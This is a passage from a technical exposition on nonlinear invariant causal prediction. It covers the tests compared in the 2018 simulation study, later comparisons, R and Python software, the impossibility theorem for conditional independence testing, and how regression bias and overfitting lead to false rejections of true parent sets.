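R = λ(K_X + λI)⁻¹,

where λ is the strength of the penalty. The entries of R·K_Y·R are then inner products between the residual features of two data points. The statistic is

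T = Σᵢⱼ (R·K_Y·R)ᵢⱼ · (R·K_E·R)ᵢⱼ.

The test statistic is large if pairs of points with similar residuals for Y also tend to have similar residuals for E. The actual test calculates K_Y from Y and X_S together, so it can also detect differences such as slopes of 1 and −1.

Under invariance, T behaves in large samples like a weighted sum of chi-squared variables. The package either approximates this distribution with a gamma distribution or simulates it. The test needs no data split, works with continuous and multivariate E, and does not assume additive noise. However, each matrix has one entry for every pair of data points, so a sample of 5,000 requires 25 million entries per matrix.

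The table compares the versions that Heinze-Deml and colleagues used in their simulations.

| Test | Model | Held-out data | Statistic | Source of the p-value | Continuous E |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Residual distribution | additive model or random forest for Y | none | difference between residual distributions | Kolmogorov–Smirnov, or Wilcoxon and Levene | no |
| Conditional quantiles | quantile regression forest for Y | none | number of points above each quantile | Fisher's exact test | no |
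| Target prediction | additive model or random forest for Y | one third | reduction in error from adding E | F-test or Wilcoxon | yes |
| Environment prediction | random forest for E | one third | increase in correct predictions from adding Y | chi-squared, or Wilcoxon for continuous E | yes |
| Residual prediction | least squares on nonlinear functions, then a random forest | none | accuracy of predicted residuals | simulated noise | yes |
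| Kernel | kernel ridge regression for features of Y and E | none | summed products of residual similarities | gamma approximation or simulation | yes |

### The simulation study of 2018

Heinze-Deml and colleagues compared the tests in 27,478 simulated data sets from 1,240 different settings. Every data set came from the same causal graph of six variables, with one chosen at random as the target. There were three environments, one without interventions and two with. The interventions either shifted a variable or replaced its value, and were never applied to the target itself.

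The sample size ranged from 100 to 5,000. The effects followed one of four functions: a straight line, a line that is flat below zero, a square root that keeps the sign of its argument, or a sine wave. The effects of several parents were added in half the settings and multiplied in the other half. The noise ranged from nearly normal to extremely heavy-tailed.

The comparison covered 22 methods, including 15 versions of the six tests. The others included the linear version of invariant causal prediction, three methods that try to recover the whole causal graph, and random guessing. Two measures summarised the results. The family-wise error rate is the share of data sets for which a method reports at least one variable that is not a parent. The Jaccard similarity is the number of variables that are both parents and reported, divided by the number that are either. If the parents are X₁ and X₃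 and the method reports only X₁, the similarity is one half. It is 1 if the set of parents and the set of reported variables are equal, including when both are empty.

All six tests had family-wise error rates close to or below 5 percent, the level the researchers had chosen. The methods that reconstruct the whole graph had much higher rates. Most of these methods relied on assumptions that the simulated data violated, so their results provide little evidence of how they perform when those assumptions hold.

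The average Jaccard similarity was around 0.4 for most of the tests. This is not far above one third, the average for a method that always reports no parents. Two of the six possible targets had no parents, so that method would score 1 on those and 0 on the other four. Random guessing that respected the 5 percent limit did not do much worse than the tests either.

Results differed more between targets than between tests. For a target with a single parent, the best similarity was about one third. For the target with three parents, it was about a tenth, because the tests often accepted a subset of the parents, which limits the intersection to that subset. Another target was difficult because one of its causes affected it along two paths that nearly cancelled out. Many sets then passed the test, often including the empty set.

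Sine waves were the hardest of the four functions, and multiplied effects were often harder than added ones. Intervening on every variable except the target did not give the highest power. Heinze-Deml and colleagues suggest that the two environments with interventions were then too similar, since they differed only in the strength of the interventions.

"Invariant Causal Prediction for Nonlinear Models" recommends the residual distribution test with a generalised additive model and the Wilcoxon and Levene tests. For every target, this test performed as well as the best one, or nearly so. It cannot be used with a continuous environment variable E, and for that case the paper's results favour residual prediction with random features.

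The recommendation is based on simulations that suited the residual test. The noise was additive in every simulated data set, so the test's main assumption always held. A study with models like Y = X·N might well have favoured the quantile or kernel test. The kernel test was also at a disadvantage because the version in the study did not tune its settings with Gaussian process regression, which the current package does by default. The additive model, however, did well even though half of the simulation settings multiplied the effects of the parents, which such a model cannot fit properly.

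### False rejections that do not show in the error rate

The method can have a low family-wise error rate even if it often rejects the true parents, because reporting no variables never counts as an error. The same is true of the linear method on nonlinear data.

A small example by Heinze-Deml and colleagues shows how often this can happen. The causal graph is a chain in which X₁ causes X₂ and X₂ causes X₃. The target is X₂, so its only parent is X₁. There are six environments, with interventions that shift X₁ in two of them and X₃ in four. The researchers applied all 15 versions of the tests to the same data set, with these results:

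| Decision about {X₁} | Other accepted sets | Report | Number of versions |
|---|---|---|---|
| accepted | none, or only {X₁, X₃} | X₁ | 7 |
| accepted | the empty set, {X₃} or both, and {X₁, X₃} | nothing | 3 |
| rejected | none | nothing | 4 |
| rejected | the empty set and {X₁, X₃} | nothing | 1 |

Five of the 15 versions rejected the true parent set: the two residual prediction tests with polynomials and three of the five tests with ordinary random forests. None of the 15 reported a false cause, so none made an error that counts toward the family-wise error rate. All four versions with an additive model accepted {X₁}. One data set is not enough to estimate error rates, but the result fits the recommendation.

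Ten of the versions also accepted {X₁, X₃}, which is not invariant because the environments shift X₃, an effect of the target. Accepting it can add a false cause to the report only if the test also rejects {X₁}. The version in the last row of the table rejected {X₁}, and it reported no false cause only because it also accepted the empty set.

The simulation study shows an indirect sign of the same problem. For one target, power fell when the sample size rose from 2,000 to 5,000. Heinze-Deml and colleagues attribute the drop to more frequent rejections of the true parents.

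### Comparisons from 2025 and 2026

The more informative measure is how often a test rejects the true parents. Patel reports this rate for five test designs, each run at the 5 percent significance level on simulated data with ten predictors, 2,000 data points and five environments. The causal mechanisms were linear, nonlinear but always increasing, or saturating, where the effect levels off.

Patel's first design fits a kernel regression to the pooled data, groups data points with similar predictions, and compares the residuals of the environments within each group. It rejected the true parents in 49 percent of the linear data sets, 50 percent of the increasing ones and 24 percent of the saturating ones. Points with the same predicted value can have very different predictors, so grouping them this way does not make the environments comparable, and the model's errors then look like differences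 between environments.

A richer regression model, with a linear part and random Fourier features at several scales, reduced these rates to 6, 2 and 16 percent without any grouping. This design is close to the residual distribution test. Patel attributes the remaining errors for the saturating mechanism to the spread of the residuals, which varied with the predictors, and the predictors took different values in different environments.

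Patel's preferred design groups data points with similar predictors and shuffles the environment labels only within each group. Its error rates were 7, 6 and 9 percent. But it had only 28 percent power against sets that contained the parents and an effect of the target, compared with 86 percent for the same model without groups. A test based on the GCM rejected the true parents almost every time, mainly because the environments hardly overlapped.

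Patel also found false causes in a separate experiment with 1,000 predictors. A preliminary step selected a small number of predictors, and the procedure then reported the intersection of the accepted sets. With 1,000 data points, it reported an average of 0.38 false causes per data set. With 2,000, it reported none. Patel attributes the false causes to rejections of the true parents, so the mistakes don't always cancel the way they did in the chain example.

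The linear version of invariant causal prediction performed well in this experiment, although the relations were nonlinear. With 250 data points, its average Jaccard similarity was 0.31, compared with 0 for the intersection of the kernel-based sets. With 2,000 data points, the values were 0.50 and 0.41, and neither method reported a false cause. But the relations always increased, so a straight line probably approximated them tolerably well. Eight data sets per sample size are too few for a precise comparison.

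Kernel tests have changed more than the other types since 2018. Bergen and colleagues replace kernel ridge regression with random forests, which need less tuning. This version had at least as much power as every other method they compared in their two nonlinear settings, and it controlled the type I error well across a range of settings. They have not yet studied mixed data types, such as a continuous outcome with a categorical environment, which is the usual case in invariant causal prediction.

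None of these studies repeats the comparison of all six tests. The 2018 study remains the broadest, but its main measure of error cannot show which tests reject the true parents too often. Patel's results do show this, but for fewer designs and settings. They also suggest that the choice of regression model can matter more than the choice of statistic.

### Software

Heinze-Deml and Peters published the R package nonlinearICP in July 2017. It runs the whole procedure, using tests from CondIndTests. The default is the recommended test, with an additive model, the Wilcoxon and Levene tests, and a level of 5 percent. Users can substitute any function that takes Y, E and X_S and returns a test result, including newer tests.

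The number of candidate sets doubles with every additional predictor, so the package has several ways to save time. It can stop once the accepted sets have no variable in common, because further tests cannot change the result. It can also test each set on a tenth of the data first and move to larger samples only if the test does not reject the set. Heinze-Deml and colleagues note in the manual that this second method requires another Bonferroni correction.

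A third option is to select the most important predictors with a random forest before the tests begin. By default, this keeps about the square root of the number of predictors, for example 4 out of 16. The manual warns that the selection may exclude parents. This would undermine the coverage guarantee, because the procedure would not test the true parent set.

CondIndTests has had no release since version 0.1.5 in November 2019. In May 2026 it still installed on current versions of R, with minor notes but no errors, and had about 200 downloads a month. By default, its prediction tests hold out a fifth of the data instead of the third used in the 2018 study, and residual prediction uses 100 simulated sets of noise instead of 250. With 100 sets, the p-value can only change in steps of about 0.01, which is coarse for a level of 0.05 and too coarse for a strict Bonferroni correction.

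The Python package causal-learn includes the kernel test. *Scalable Causal Discovery from Recursive Nonlinear Data* (2025) compares newer methods with this test and with a version that replaces the full kernel matrices with random Fourier features.

Researchers working on invariance now also write their own code. *Prediction-Intervention Games and Invariant Sets* includes an experiment with a light tunnel, a physical device with computer-controlled lamps, filters and sensors. The target is whether a sensor reading exceeds a threshold. The researchers tested all 128 subsets of the seven predictors on 30,000 measurements from three environments. Each test used random forests with 500 trees and a covariance between residuals. The code was a Python version of a test from another R package, tramicp. The computations took minutes on an ordinary Apple processor, so computing time is no longer much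 of an obstacle with a handful of predictors.

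## Why can no test be valid for every possible regression function?

All six tests that Heinze-Deml and colleagues compared can reject the true parents if the fitted model is poor. Ideally, a test would keep its level for any relation between Y and X_S, but Shah and Peters proved that such a test is useless if X_S is continuous.

Suppose X_S is continuous, like a dose measured with unlimited precision, and a test rejects with probability at most α under every distribution of Y, E and X_S that satisfies Y ⫫ E | X_S. By the theorem, the test also rejects with probability at most α under every distribution that violates this condition. Ignoring the data and rejecting at random with probability α would therefore detect violations at least as often. The theorem holds for every sample size, even if all the variables have known upper and lower limits.

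Shah and Peters state the theorem for three continuous variables but note that only X_S has to be continuous. The theorem therefore covers a discrete environment label, such as the hospital, which means it also covers tests that compare two conditional distributions. Neykov, Balakrishnan and Wasserman (2020), in *Minimax Optimal Conditional Independence Testing*, prove a version in which both Y and E are discrete, so the impossibility also holds for a yes-or-no outcome.

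These proofs treat the environment of each data point as random. In many studies, the researcher fixes the group sizes, for example by recruiting 500 patients at each hospital. *General Frameworks for Conditional Two-Sample Testing* (Lee, Cha and Kim, 2024) proves the same result for fixed group sizes, even if both groups cover the same values of X_S. The paper also shows how to extend the large-sample guarantees of existing tests to fixed group sizes, by leaving out some data so that the group sizes vary as they would by chance. With 500 patients per hospital and a tuning parameter of 0.05, the paper's formula keeps 874 of the 1,000 patients.

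Suppose invariant causal prediction is applied to two continuous predictors, X₁ and X₂. It can report X₁ only if it rejects {X₂}. A test that is valid at the 5 percent level for every distribution rejects {X₂} at most 5 percent of the time when {X₂} is invariant and, by the theorem, also when it is not. The procedure therefore reports X₁ in at most 5 percent of samples, however strong the effect of X₁ is.

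### Hiding the outcome in the dose

The proof takes a distribution that is not invariant and turns it into an invariant one that looks almost the same. Suppose the dose in the drug study is continuous, and that at any given dose, blood pressure drops by about 5 points more at hospital B than at hospital A. The set {dose} is then not invariant. Now change every patient's record in four steps, assuming that all drops are between 0 and 100 points:

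1. Cut off the drop after the first decimal.
2. Cut off the dose after the sixth decimal.
3. Write the three digits of the drop into the seventh to ninth decimals of the dose.
4. Fill the later decimals of both numbers with random digits.

Here are two patients before and after the change.

| | Dose before | Drop before | Dose after | Drop after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hospital A | 12.483917264… | 8.31… | 12.483917083… | 8.36… |
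| Hospital B | 12.483917590… | 13.64… | 12.483917136… | 13.62… |

No dose has changed by more than a millionth of a milligram, and no drop by more than a tenth of a point. But {dose} is now invariant, because the hospital adds no information about the drop once the full dose is known. The full dose gives the drop to one decimal, and the drop's remaining decimals are random digits independent of the hospital.

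This requires an absurd regression function. Each time the dose increases by a millionth of a milligram, the predicted drop rises from 0 to 100 points and falls back to 0.

Suppose a test rejected {dose} in 80 percent of samples before the change. The new data are almost identical, so the test still rejects {dose} in about 80 percent of samples, but now every rejection is a type I error. A test that also keeps the 5 percent level for the sawtooth therefore cannot reject {dose} much more than 5 percent of the time under the original distribution. Hiding the digits in later decimal places makes the two data sets as similar as necessary.

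*On the Hardness of Conditional Independence Testing In Practice* (He, Pogodin et al., 2025) gives a shorter example. Two variables each equal the thirtieth decimal of a third variable, plus independent noise. To anyone who doesn't know which decimal to check, the first two variables look strongly dependent and the third looks irrelevant.

The proof is hardest for tests that check remote decimals. For instance, a test could accept {dose} whenever the seventh to ninth decimals match the drop. Shah and Peters construct a huge number of codes for the hidden digits and show by a counting argument that the test fails to detect at least one of them. Neykov and colleagues found a simpler construction. They divide the range of X_S into short intervals, and each interval into tiny cells, one for every combination of rounded values of the other two variables. Then they move each data point to the cell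 for its combination. The cell determines both rounded values, so the two variables become independent given X_S.

### Exact tests for the empty set and for repeated values

The empty set contains no variable in which to hide digits. Testing it means testing whether Y and E are independent, and a permutation test does this exactly. If the outcome does not depend on the hospital, every assignment of hospital labels to patients is equally likely. With eight patients from each of two hospitals, there are 12,870 possible assignments. The p-value is the share of assignments in which the hospitals differ at least as much as in the observed data. The Wilcoxon p-value for the empty set in the invented 16-patient data set is calculated this way, with ranks used to measure the difference.

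If X_S has only a few possible values, the researcher can test S without a regression model by shuffling the labels separately within each value. In the same data set, there are six ways to assign the labels at each of the three doses, so there are 6 · 6 · 6 = 216 assignments in total. The drops at hospital A add up to 56.8 points, and the average sum over all 216 assignments is 60. In 84 assignments the sum is at least as far from 60 as in the real data, so the p-value is 84/216, or 0.39, and the test accepts {dose}.

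With a continuous dose, no two patients have the same dose, so there is nothing to shuffle. *Local permutation tests for conditional independence* (Kim, Neykov and colleagues, 2021) shows that the obstacle is the lack of repeated values, which can also affect discrete predictors. Suppose there are 1,000 patients and 60 independent yes-or-no predictors, each equally likely to be yes or no. There are about 10¹⁸ possible combinations, so two patients will almost never share one. By the paper's bound, a test that keeps the 5 percent level for all discrete X_S has at most about 6.4 percent power here.

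### Three meanings of "valid"

Statisticians use the word "level" for guarantees of very different strength. Let R_n(P) be the probability that a test rejects when n data points come from an invariant distribution P, and let 𝒫 be the class of invariant distributions for which the test should work. Shah and Peters distinguish three guarantees:

- Finite-sample level: R_n(P) ≤ α for every P in 𝒫, at the actual sample size n.
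- Uniform asymptotic level: lim sup_{n→∞} sup_{P∈𝒫} R_n(P) ≤ α. In large samples, even the worst distribution in the class has a type I error rate of about α or less.
- Pointwise asymptotic level: lim sup_{n→∞} R_n(P) ≤ α for each P in 𝒫. The necessary sample size can be different for every distribution and has no upper limit.

The sawtooth shows why the pointwise guarantee is weak. With enough data, a flexible regression method can learn a function with a million teeth per milligram, and the type I error rate for this distribution can then fall to 5 percent. But at any sample size, some sawtooths are still too fine for the method to have learned, so a researcher with 2,000 data points cannot tell from the guarantee whether that is enough.

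The impossibility theorem rules out useful tests with finite-sample level or with uniform asymptotic level over all invariant distributions. It leaves open whether a useful test can have pointwise level, a question that *Conditional Independence Is Not (Quite) Pointwise Testable* (2026) answers with a qualified no. *Topological Criteria for Hypothesis Testing with Finite-Precision Measurements* (2026) shows that a consistent test exists if the distribution of either Y or E varies regularly with X_S. A consistent test is one that makes the right decision in the long run.

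According to Shah and Peters, the kernel conditional independence test has only a pointwise guarantee. Kim and colleagues say the same of most tests whose p-values come from a large-sample approximation. The GCM is an exception, with uniform level over classes of distributions where its regressions are accurate enough. The Wilcoxon, Kolmogorov–Smirnov and Fisher tests have finite-sample level when applied to the true noise or the true quantiles, but invariant causal prediction applies them to estimates, for which the guarantee does not hold.

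### Assumptions that make testing possible

A test can be both valid and powerful if it only has to be valid for a smaller class of distributions. The coverage guarantee only requires that the distribution of Y, E and the true parents belongs to this class, so the researcher does not have to assume anything about how Y relates to its effects.

One option is to assume smoothness, as Neykov and colleagues do by requiring that the distributions of Y and E change by at most L·|x − x′| between two values x and x′ of X_S, for some constant L. The sawtooth does not meet this condition unless L is very large. Under this assumption, for discrete Y and E and a single continuous predictor, the smallest violation of invariance that a test can reliably detect shrinks in proportion to n^(−2/5). Detecting a violation half as large therefore takes about 5.7 times as much data, compared with four times in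 an ordinary parametric model.

Smoothness also makes it possible to shuffle labels among patients with similar doses, as in Patel's preferred design. Kim and colleagues divide the range of X_S into bins of width h for this. Under one of their smoothness conditions, the type I error rate is at most

α + C·L²·h²·√n,

where C is a constant. For fixed bins, this bound gets worse as the sample grows, because a larger sample can reveal smaller differences between patients in the same bin. Sixteen times as much data requires bins half as wide. Narrow bins have a cost too, since they leave fewer patients to shuffle and so reduce power. Chen, Hore and Barber (2026), in *Local permutation tests for conditional independence*, choose the bins after looking at X_S, for example by pairing each patient with a neighbour in the order of doses. They prove bounds on the type I error rate for finite samples,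 and show that under smoothness even bins of two patients cost only a limited amount of power.

Another option is to assume that the effect goes in one direction. *Testing conditional independence under isotonicity* (Hore, Soloff and colleagues, 2025) presents a test that needs no smoothness if a higher dose never makes a large drop less likely. The test can pair each patient at hospital B with one at hospital A who received a higher dose. If the hospital is irrelevant, the patient with the higher dose should have the larger drop at least about half the time. If the patient at B has the larger drop in all of ten separate pairs, the p-value is 1/2¹⁰, or about 0.001. The test keeps its level in finite samples for any pairing that the researcher chooses without looking at the outcomes. But it will miss a difference between hospitals that is too small to outweigh the difference in dose. The assumption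 is natural for some causes but plainly wrong for others, such as a drug that harms at high doses.

A third possibility is to know the probability of each environment at every value of X_S. The researcher can then repeatedly draw new environment labels with these probabilities and compare the results with the real data, which gives an exact test without any assumption about Y. These probabilities are seldom known in invariant causal prediction, because environments usually change the predictors in unknown ways. The test would be possible for the set {dose} if a trial protocol specified how each hospital draws its doses at random.

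Assuming additive normal noise is not enough if the regression function can be anything. One can hide the hospital in the dose instead of in the drop, by setting the seventh decimal of the dose to 0 for hospital A and 1 for hospital B. The drop is then a function of the dose plus the same normal noise as before, but the function jumps by 5 points whenever that decimal changes between 0 and 1. A researcher who assumes normal noise must therefore also limit the function, for instance to a cubic polynomial.

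Even linear relations with normal noise can be too general for a valid test to have power. Lundborg, Shah and Peters (2021), in *Conditional Independence Testing in Hilbert Spaces with Applications to Functional Data Analysis*, study predictors that are whole curves, such as recordings of brain activity. A linear effect of a curve can have infinitely many coefficients. They prove that no valid test has any power in this setting, even if all variables are jointly normal and the researcher knows the distribution of the curve in X_S.

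He et al. trace the whole problem to one step of the kernel test: estimating the mean of the kernel features of Y and of E at each value of X_S. If the researcher knew the true means, a simple threshold would give a test that controls its level at every sample size and detects any fixed violation in a large enough sample, although this threshold is far too cautious for practical use.

A nonlinear version of invariant causal prediction therefore always assumes something about the complexity of the relations, if only through its choice of regression method. Shah and Peters consider that choice an acceptable way to state the assumption, because statisticians have more experience choosing a regression method than guessing the form of an entire joint distribution. A real dose is unlikely to encode the outcome in its seventh decimal, and He and colleagues doubt that such hidden digits explain why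 popular tests so often reject true independence. They attribute the rejections to ordinary errors in the estimated means.

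## How do estimation error and model complexity lead to wrong decisions?

A regression error far too small to matter for prediction can make a test reject the true parents. Suppose that the drop in blood pressure has a standard deviation of 10 points among patients on the same dose. The fitted curve is a quarter of a point too low at the doses that hospital A mostly prescribes, and a quarter of a point too high at those of hospital B. These errors are too small to see in a plot, but they make the mean residuals of the two hospitals differ by half a point. With 10,000 patients, a test at the 5 percent level then rejects the true parent set {dose} about 71 percent of the time.

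### From a small bias to a false rejection

Let f(x) be the true mean of Y when its parents have the value x, and let δ(x) be f(x) minus the value that the pooled regression predicts. With additive noise, the residual of a data point is

ε + δ(X).

The noise averages zero in every environment, so the mean residual in an environment is the average of the fit's error δ over the predictor values in that environment. A regression's errors usually average to zero over the pooled data, but not within each environment. Let Δ be the difference between the averages of δ in two environments. If X had the same distribution in both, Δ would be zero for any δ. But invariant causal prediction needs environments that change the distribution of the predictors, and those changes make a poor fit look like a violation of invariance.

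If each environment has n/2 data points and the noise has standard deviation σ, the difference between the two mean residuals has a standard error of 2σ/√n. The bias therefore shifts the z-statistic, which is the difference divided by its standard error, by

√n · Δ / (2σ).

A two-sided test at the 5 percent level rejects when z is above 1.96 or below −1.96. With Δ = 0.05σ, as in the hospital example, the results are these:

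| Data points | Shift in z | False rejections |
|---|---|---|
| 400 | 0.50 | 8% |
| 2,000 | 1.12 | 20% |
| 5,000 | 1.77 | 42% |
| 10,000 | 2.50 | 71% |

The table keeps Δ fixed, but in practice more data also improve the regression and so reduce Δ. If Δ shrinks more slowly than 1/√n, false rejections become more frequent as the sample grows.

In the 2018 simulations, power for one target fell when the sample grew from 2,000 to 5,000. Heinze-Deml and colleagues attribute this to bias in the regressions, which causes deviations that become significant only in the larger sample. Their explanation is plausible because false rejections in the table double between these two sample sizes.

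Comparisons of variance are less sensitive to this kind of error. The residual variance in an environment is σ² plus the variance of δ there, so errors of up to 0.05σ raise it by at most 0.25%.

Tests that do not compare residuals have the same problem. Suppose the drug works better in older patients, and hospital B treats older patients and prescribes higher doses. An additive model of dose and age cannot represent the interaction between them. Adding the hospital label then improves the predictions, because the label indicates where the model's errors tend to be positive. A test that predicts the environment can also go wrong. If a forest has learned the link between dose and hospital imperfectly, adding the drop in blood pressure can improve its prediction of the hospital, because the drop carries information about the dose. Y and E both depend on X_S, and any part of this dependence that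 the models miss looks like a direct link between Y and E.

### Why the bias shrinks slowly

The simplest flexible regression predicts Y at x by averaging the data points between x − h and x + h. A straight line passes through such an average unharmed, but a curve does not. If f″ is the second derivative of f and the data are spread evenly over the window, the average is off by about

f″(x) · h² / 6.

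A narrower window reduces this bias but contains fewer points, so the prediction becomes noisier, with variance proportional to 1/(nh). The mean squared error is lowest when the squared bias, which is proportional to h⁴, shrinks at the same rate as the variance. The best h is then proportional to n^(−1/5), and the bias to n^(−2/5).

This compromise is good for prediction but not for a test. Averaging thousands of residuals removes most of the noise in the fitted curve but leaves the bias, which has the same sign wherever the curve bends the same way. The bias shifts z by an amount proportional to √n · n^(−2/5) = n^(1/10), which grows with the sample size.

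With d input variables, the window becomes a box containing a number of points proportional to n·h^d, and the bias of the best predictor shrinks only as n^(−2/(4+d)).

| Predictors in S | Data needed to halve the bias | Shift in z with ten times the data |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5.7 times as much | 1.3 times as large |
| 2 | 8 times | 1.5 times |
| 4 | 16 times | 1.8 times |
| 8 | 64 times | 2.2 times |

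Halving an error proportional to 1/√n would take only four times as much data. Smoother functions are easier to estimate, but the error for a function of d variables with β derivatives usually shrinks at the rate n^(−β/(2β+d)), and β/(2β+d) is below 1/2 for every β. Shah and Peters' GCM can work with rates of around n^(−1/4) because it multiplies the errors of two regressions.

An additive model learns almost as fast as a model with one predictor, even when S is large, which may partly explain why it did so well in 2018. But if the true effects interact, some of its bias remains no matter how much data it has.

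Rough functions make these problems worse. Averaging over a window with h = 0.25 reduces the height of the wave sin(x) by 1 percent but that of sin(2πx) by 36 percent. Reducing the second loss to 1 percent requires a window about six times narrower, and therefore about six times as much data to keep the same number of points in each window. The function sin(2πx) was the hardest in the 2018 simulations.

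Estimation error may not be the only reason the empty set is accepted. If the target depends on a parent X through sin(2πX), and X is normal with a standard deviation of 1, most values of X span about four full waves. Shifting the mean of X then leaves the distribution of sin(2πX) almost unchanged. Such an intervention barely affects the target, so the empty set would pass even a perfect test.

### Models that fit too closely

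A regression tree with a single data point in every leaf predicts each training value exactly. All residuals are then zero, so the test cannot detect any difference in residuals between environments.

Milder overfitting also reduces the test's power. Suppose Y is higher by c in one of two environments that are equally common at every value of X_S, so S is not invariant. A tree has m points in each leaf, and X_S hardly varies within a leaf. Each point contributes 1/m of its own leaf's average, so the average absorbs part of the difference that the test is meant to find. The difference between the mean residuals shrinks from c to c(m − 1)/m. The standard deviation of the residuals also shrinks, by a factor of √((m − 1)/m), which partly offsets the loss and leaves the shift in z multiplied by √((m − 1)/m). If a perfect pooled regression would give 80 percent power, leaves of five points give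 71 percent, and leaves of two give 51 percent.

Overfitting can also cause false rejections. The residual variance in a leaf of m points is σ²(m − 1)/m. If hospital A mostly prescribes unusual doses, its patients may be in leaves of two, while hospital B's are in leaves of 20. The residual variances are then 0.5σ² and 0.95σ², even though the noise is the same at both hospitals. With enough data, Levene's test will reject {dose}.

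Tests that multiply the residuals from a regression for Y by those from a regression for E are more vulnerable. Suppose both regressions use the same k freely fitted coefficients. Both sets of residuals then vary in only n − k directions, and the usual standard error of the average product is √(1 − k/n) times what it should be. If k is half of n, a test at the nominal 5 percent level rejects a true null hypothesis about 17 percent of the time.

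### In-sample and held-out residuals

Fitting the model without a data point prevents that point from influencing its own prediction.

| Residuals | How to obtain them | Points available for the test | Main drawback |
|---|---|---|---|
| In-sample | fit one model to all the data | all | each point pulls the fit towards itself |
| Out-of-bag | predict each point from the trees whose random resample omitted it | all | only about 37 percent of the trees contribute to each prediction |
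| Held-out | fit the model to one part of the data and test on the other | only the held-out part | less data for both steps |
| Cross-fitted | split the data into parts and predict each from a model fitted to the others | all | each model learns from less data |

The last three prevent violations from being missed because the model has memorised them. They do not remove the bias, since a window that is too wide flattens a curve as much for new data points as for old ones. He and colleagues therefore warn that sample splitting alone does not prevent false rejections. Once the model is fitted, δ is a fixed function, so a larger test sample only makes it easier to detect.

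Splitting can also introduce error. Suppose, as an extreme case, that hospital A gives all 1,000 of its patients 5 milligrams and hospital B gives all 1,000 of its patients 20. The researcher uses half the patients at each hospital to estimate the mean drop at each dose and the other half for the test. This model has no bias, but all the held-out residuals at a hospital share the random error of its estimated mean, which has the same variance as the mean of the 500 test patients. The difference between the hospitals' mean residuals therefore has twice the variance that a standard test assumes, and the false rejection rate is again 17 percent. In-sample residuals would average exactly zero at both hospitals, so a comparison of their means would never reject. Both effects shrink as the doses at the two hospitals become more similar.

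Shah and Peters usually recommend computing the GCM from in-sample residuals. Errors on new data tend to be larger and depend more on how the predictors are distributed, so the type I error is typically better controlled without sample splitting. They use separate training data mainly to prove results about power. The guarantee by Bergen and colleagues likewise depends only on the model's errors at the data points used to fit it. However, tests of whether an extra variable improves prediction still need held-out data.

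### Tuning for prediction and tuning for a test

Researchers usually tune a model by cross-validation, which selects the settings with the lowest prediction error. The calculation with windows suggests that a test needs a narrower window than cross-validation would select, because the test can average away extra noise but not extra bias. For the bias to be negligible, h² has to shrink faster than 1/√n, so h has to shrink faster than n^(−1/4). With d predictors, the number of points per box then grows more slowly than n^(1 − d/4). This leaves plenty of points with one predictor, but with four or more the boxes end up empty, and no width is suitable for simple averaging.

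In simulations by Bergen and colleagues, tuning had a large effect, though not always in the same direction. They tested independence given seven predictors, with 500 to 2,000 data points and 100 repetitions per setting. Kernel ridge regression with a fixed, very light penalty produced too many false rejections. Choosing the penalty by cross-validation brought the false rejection rates close to 5 percent in two of the four settings where independence held, and left them slightly too high in a third. It also reduced power, so some of the earlier power had come from a general tendency to reject.

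Automatic tuning of random forests made one of the competing tests, the projected covariance measure, less reliable. This test checks whether one variable helps to predict the mean of another. When the software tuned the depth of the trees and the number of predictors considered at each split, the test rejected true independence more than half the time in three of the four settings. Bergen and colleagues then fixed the forests at 700 trees, with all seven predictors considered at each split and small leaves. This brought the error rate in the hardest setting close to 5 percent at every sample size.

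In that setting, both variables followed the wave sin(2πx), where x is one of the predictors. Tuning the penalty of the kernel regression did not help, probably because it left the kernel width unchanged. The width was set according to the typical distance between data points, which is about 3.6 for seven standard normal predictors, whereas the wave repeats at intervals of 1.

They also repeated an older simulation with one to five predictors and only 200 or 400 data points. When all the predictors mattered, every test, including their own with random forests, rejected slightly too often for the larger sets.

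### Shuffling estimated residuals

To try to avoid assumptions about the noise, a researcher could use a permutation test: fit the regression, shuffle the residuals among the data points many times, and check whether the real residuals differ more between environments than the shuffled ones. Pfister, Bühlmann and Peters (2018), in *Invariant Causal Prediction for Sequential Data*, consider this for time-ordered data without known environments. Their main test assumes a linear model with normal noise, so they can simulate the scaled residuals exactly, as in the residual prediction test. For nonlinear functions or other noise, they suggest shuffling the residuals over time but call this "only a heuristic". It is approximately justified if the estimated function is very close to the true one, but they found it difficult to prove anything precise about its level.

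Shuffling would be exact for the true noise terms, but not for estimated residuals. If the fitted curve is biased, each residual includes δ(x), which depends on the predictors and therefore on the environment. Shuffling spreads these errors evenly over the environments, so the shuffled differences are centred on zero while the observed difference is centred on Δ. The false rejection rates are then about the same as those in the table for the z-statistic.

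Estimation error can affect the test even when the regression is unbiased. In the invented data set of 16 patients, the residuals of hospital A for the set {dose} add up to −3.2. If all 16 residuals are shuffled freely, this sum has a standard deviation of 4.0. The exact test shuffles only among patients on the same dose, which gives 3.6. Because the hospitals prescribe different doses, the three fitted means absorb some of the chance differences between hospitals. Free shuffling ignores this, which makes the test slightly too cautious here.

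### Calibrating kernel tests

Recent kernel tests work similarly, but flip the signs of the residuals at random instead of shuffling them. He and colleagues show why this does not protect against regression error. Random signs give a distribution centred on zero, so the rejection threshold shrinks in proportion to 1/n, where n is the number of test points. With a fixed regression error, the test statistic approaches a positive constant, so the test becomes practically certain to reject as n grows.

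They work out this constant for the case where the test uses Y and E themselves as features. Write δ_Y and δ_E for the errors of the two regressions, and let X and X′ be the predictors of two independent data points. If Y and E are independent given X, the constant is the average of

k(X, X′) · δ_Y(X) · δ_Y(X′) · δ_E(X) · δ_E(X′),

where the kernel k measures how similar X and X′ are. The errors of a regression usually change smoothly with X, so two similar points tend to have errors of the same sign, and the average is positive. Training the two regressions on separate data does not prevent this. For the test to be valid in large samples, the average has to shrink faster than 1/n.

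In experiments with a standard normal X, Y was cos(X) plus noise and the continuous environment E was exp(X) plus noise. With 1,000 data points to train the regressions and 200 for the test, the type I error stayed under control for every width of the kernel k. With only 200 training points, it rose sharply for some widths.

The kernel width also determines the power. When there was a violation, the correlation between the noise in Y and in E alternated between positive and negative as X changed. A wide kernel averaged this correlation out, and the GCM could not detect the violation at all. He and colleagues therefore chose the width that maximised the estimated power on the training data. They detected many more true violations this way, but when the regressions were poorly trained, the procedure tended to pick widths at which the errors of the two regressions looked like dependence.

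Another experiment had three predictors and 200 training points. When Y and E depended on the same predictor, the test wrongly rejected independence in 21 percent of 100 runs, at a nominal level of 5 percent. When they depended on different predictors, the rate was 10 percent, because the two regression errors were less related. This is a problem for invariant causal prediction because the most useful environments change the parents of Y, which makes Y and E depend on the same variables.

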